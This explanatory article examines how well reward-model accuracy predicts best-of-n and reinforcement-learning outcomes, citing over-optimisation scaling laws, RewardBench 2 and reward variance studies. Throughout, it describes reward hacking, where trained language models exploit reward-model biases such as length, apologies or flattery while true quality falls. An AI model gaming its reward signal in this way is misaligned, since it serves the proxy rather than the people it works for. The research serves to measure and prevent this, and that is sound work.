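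## What a reward model's measured properties predict about training

Developers measure a reward model to predict how good a language model it will help produce. They could train a language model with every candidate, but each run is expensive, so they usually rely on accuracy on a fixed test set. That accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will do at picking the best of several responses. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well, and there developers can mainly use it to rule out reward models that are too inaccurate to use.

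In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it after each batch of scores.

### Why a fixed test set can mislead

Training changes the responses that the reward model scores. Suppose a developer trains a language model with R, the reward model from the running example. R favours longer responses, so the language model's responses get longer, until the shorter response is better in 70% of pairs. R's accuracy on those pairs is 69%, although it would still be 78% on the original test set.

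Picking the highest score also favours responses that the reward model overrates. The harm depends on the kind of error, as two hypothetical reward models show. Suppose response quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The noisy model scores each response at its true quality plus a random error, as might happen if it had learned from too few labels or careless ones. It picks the better response in 75% of random pairs. The errors have the same standard deviation as quality, 1, so on average half of a high score reflects true quality. Among 16 responses, the highest score averages 2.50, and the response that gets it has an average quality of 1.25.

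The biased model ranks 99% of responses perfectly, but the other 1% have a feature that puts them above all the rest. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If responses with the feature have a quality of −1, the biased model is right on 98% of random pairs. The chance that none of n responses has the feature is 0.99ⁿ, so the chosen response has an average quality of

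0.99ⁿ × (average quality of the best of n) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Responses to choose from | Perfect reward model | Noisy model (75% accurate) | Biased model (98% accurate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | −0.71 |

The biased model chooses better responses than the noisy one from batches of up to 16. Its choices get worse with larger batches, which are more likely to include a response with the feature. Only about two pairs in a test set of 100 random pairs would include such a response, so an evaluator could easily miss the problem.

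Selecting responses with the noisy reward model keeps improving them, with 71% of the gain from a perfect reward model. This depends on the noisy model's errors being normally distributed. If a few responses were scored far too high by chance, they would be selected and most of the gain could disappear.

### Over-optimisation

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines reward over-optimisation as training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while actual quality eventually falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the labels. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised responses against the smaller models.

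The large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality is

gain = d(α − βd)

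Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Gao and colleagues associate unpatterned error with a smaller α. Both explanations are interpretations of the curve, because the experiment didn't vary the two kinds of error separately.

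Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models that predicted held-out choices equally well would be equally robust to optimisation. This supports the use of test sets, though all these reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same source.

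Updating the reward model with new labels collected during training should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gain, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. The overall success rate can also rise while one specific kind of failure becomes more common, as *CriticHack* (2026) found in robot experiments.

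### Training on noisy labels

Random label errors seem to slow a reward model's improvement without stopping it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label training data for smaller ones. The large model compared 300 pairs of responses for each of up to 1,000 prompts. In one version, it always chose the response it scored higher. In the other, it chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels.

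The researchers then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain. With M comparisons in the training data, that gain closely followed

a + b√(log M)

For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has occurred by about 10,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels follow the curve less closely because the noise needs more labels to average out.

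These percentages describe the shape of the curve, so they don't measure how much the noise reduced quality. The noise was also fairly benign, because Bradley–Terry probabilities reverse close choices more often than clear ones. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement attributed to more labels probably came from more varied prompts.

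The experiment doesn't cover systematic label errors. If raters consistently prefer flattering responses, a reward model trained on more labels learns that preference more precisely.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Experiments with a reference model leave open whether test results predict what people think of the trained language model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It has two parts:

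- 16,038 choices that 6,120 people made between responses from 20 language models on Chatbot Arena.
- 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, each with 32 responses from the same language model.

The benchmark calculates 12 metrics. For the human choices, these include accuracy and the correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models and people's ranking. For the checkable answers, they include accuracy and the quality of the response the reward model picks from 32.

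Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the highest-scoring response with another of the 16 and trained Llama to favour the higher-scoring one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). People on Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting language models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

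Accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor of these votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Rank correlations across the 20 language models barely predicted them, perhaps because DPO depends on choices between single responses and not on averages over many. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

With nine reward models, Fisher's method gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.95 around the correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, with 49 combinations of metric and prompt category for the human choices alone, so the best correlation is likely an overestimate. The data support a positive relationship between accuracy and the votes, but they can't reliably show that accuracy predicts the votes better than the next-best metric.

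The negative result for RewardBench is also limited evidence against the benchmark. The researchers chose popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation unreliable. RewardBench may still separate good reward models from bad ones. The nine language models also differed little after training, with ratings from 1172 to 1216. Four were slightly below Llama's 1178 before this training, though within the margin of error.

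### RewardBench 2 and the results of training

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* with their performance in best-of-n sampling and in training. For best-of-n, each of 113 reward models chose one of 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. The 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation is 0.82 to 0.91, but it is probably too narrow because many of the models share training data or a base model.

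The researchers then used 17 reward models for training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Language model's average after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related base model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
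| Different base model or different training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

A 19-point difference in benchmark score among the nine reward models in the top row had almost no effect on results after training. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it raised the average by only 0.4 points. It was built on Llama, whereas the language model being trained was a Tulu model.

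Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about 0.72. Without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, the correlation is about 0.2. The 0.72 therefore mostly reflects that one reward model, which ruined the language model trained with it.

These results probably understate over-optimisation, because Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the table would not show a later collapse in quality.

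### Reward variance

A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model slowly. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above average, and the further above average they score, the more it raises it. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, each update is tiny.

Suppose a language model writes responses A and B equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank A first, so they are equally accurate. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only the two probabilities, the initial push towards A is proportional to the score gap, so it is 40 times weaker with the second reward model.

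Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant property reward variance. It is the variance of the scores over responses that the language model is likely to write to a given prompt, which is 0.16 for the first reward model above and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

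Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating the responses any better, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a large reward model as the true reward for training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's responses and other models' responses from the UltraFeedback data set. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores while keeping their order.

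| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 100% Pythia prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the imperfect reward models' gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High reward variance therefore speeds up training, but accuracy still affects the final result.

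After one pass, the gain in true reward had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

| Property | Pearson's r |
| --- | --- |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy on both | 0.94 |

Each correlation is computed from only six reward models. Fisher's confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.98 for reward variance and −0.89 to 0.69 for accuracy on Pythia's responses, so the data do not rule out accuracy being a good predictor. One of the six models was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The other five rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on Pythia's responses, so the two properties predict the ranking of their results equally well.

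The experiment proves that low variance can make an accurate reward model ineffective for training, but it can't show how often this happens with ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues also note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gain depends on which reward models are compared.

Among the five ordinary reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, a fixed data set, had the lowest accuracy on Pythia's own responses. A developer who chose by UltraFeedback accuracy would have picked the least accurate of the five for judging Pythia.

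High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true reward didn't rise correspondingly. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model being trained.

### Accuracy as a screen

The evidence for using accuracy is strongest for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, and both *RM-Bench* (2024) and Malik and colleagues found that reward models with higher benchmark scores pick better answers to coding and mathematics problems. For reinforcement learning, low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

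Accuracy is a poor way to choose among the reward models that remain. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how they over-optimise. A rare error can determine which response gets the highest score while barely affecting accuracy, as the biased model in the best-of-n example shows.

A better test set can make accuracy more informative. Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt helped more than adding prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* compares each correct solution with several wrong ones. Its scores tracked the results of optimisation closely, while those of the original RewardBench did so only weakly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless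 advises benchmark designers to treat the degree of over-optimisation as a useful tool, not as the goal itself.

Making a reward model more robust can also improve the language model trained with it. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), training with more robust reward models made responses 40% shorter and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7%. Together, these results suggest that the language models relied less on length to earn reward.

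A developer with few labels can therefore use a first batch, preferably on responses from the language model to be trained, to reject inaccurate reward models. The next labels are more useful on the responses that each remaining reward model scores highest. In the best-of-n example, only 1% of ordinary responses have the overrated feature, but 92% of the responses that the biased model picks from sets of 256 have it. An expert who read ten of those picks would probably notice the problem.
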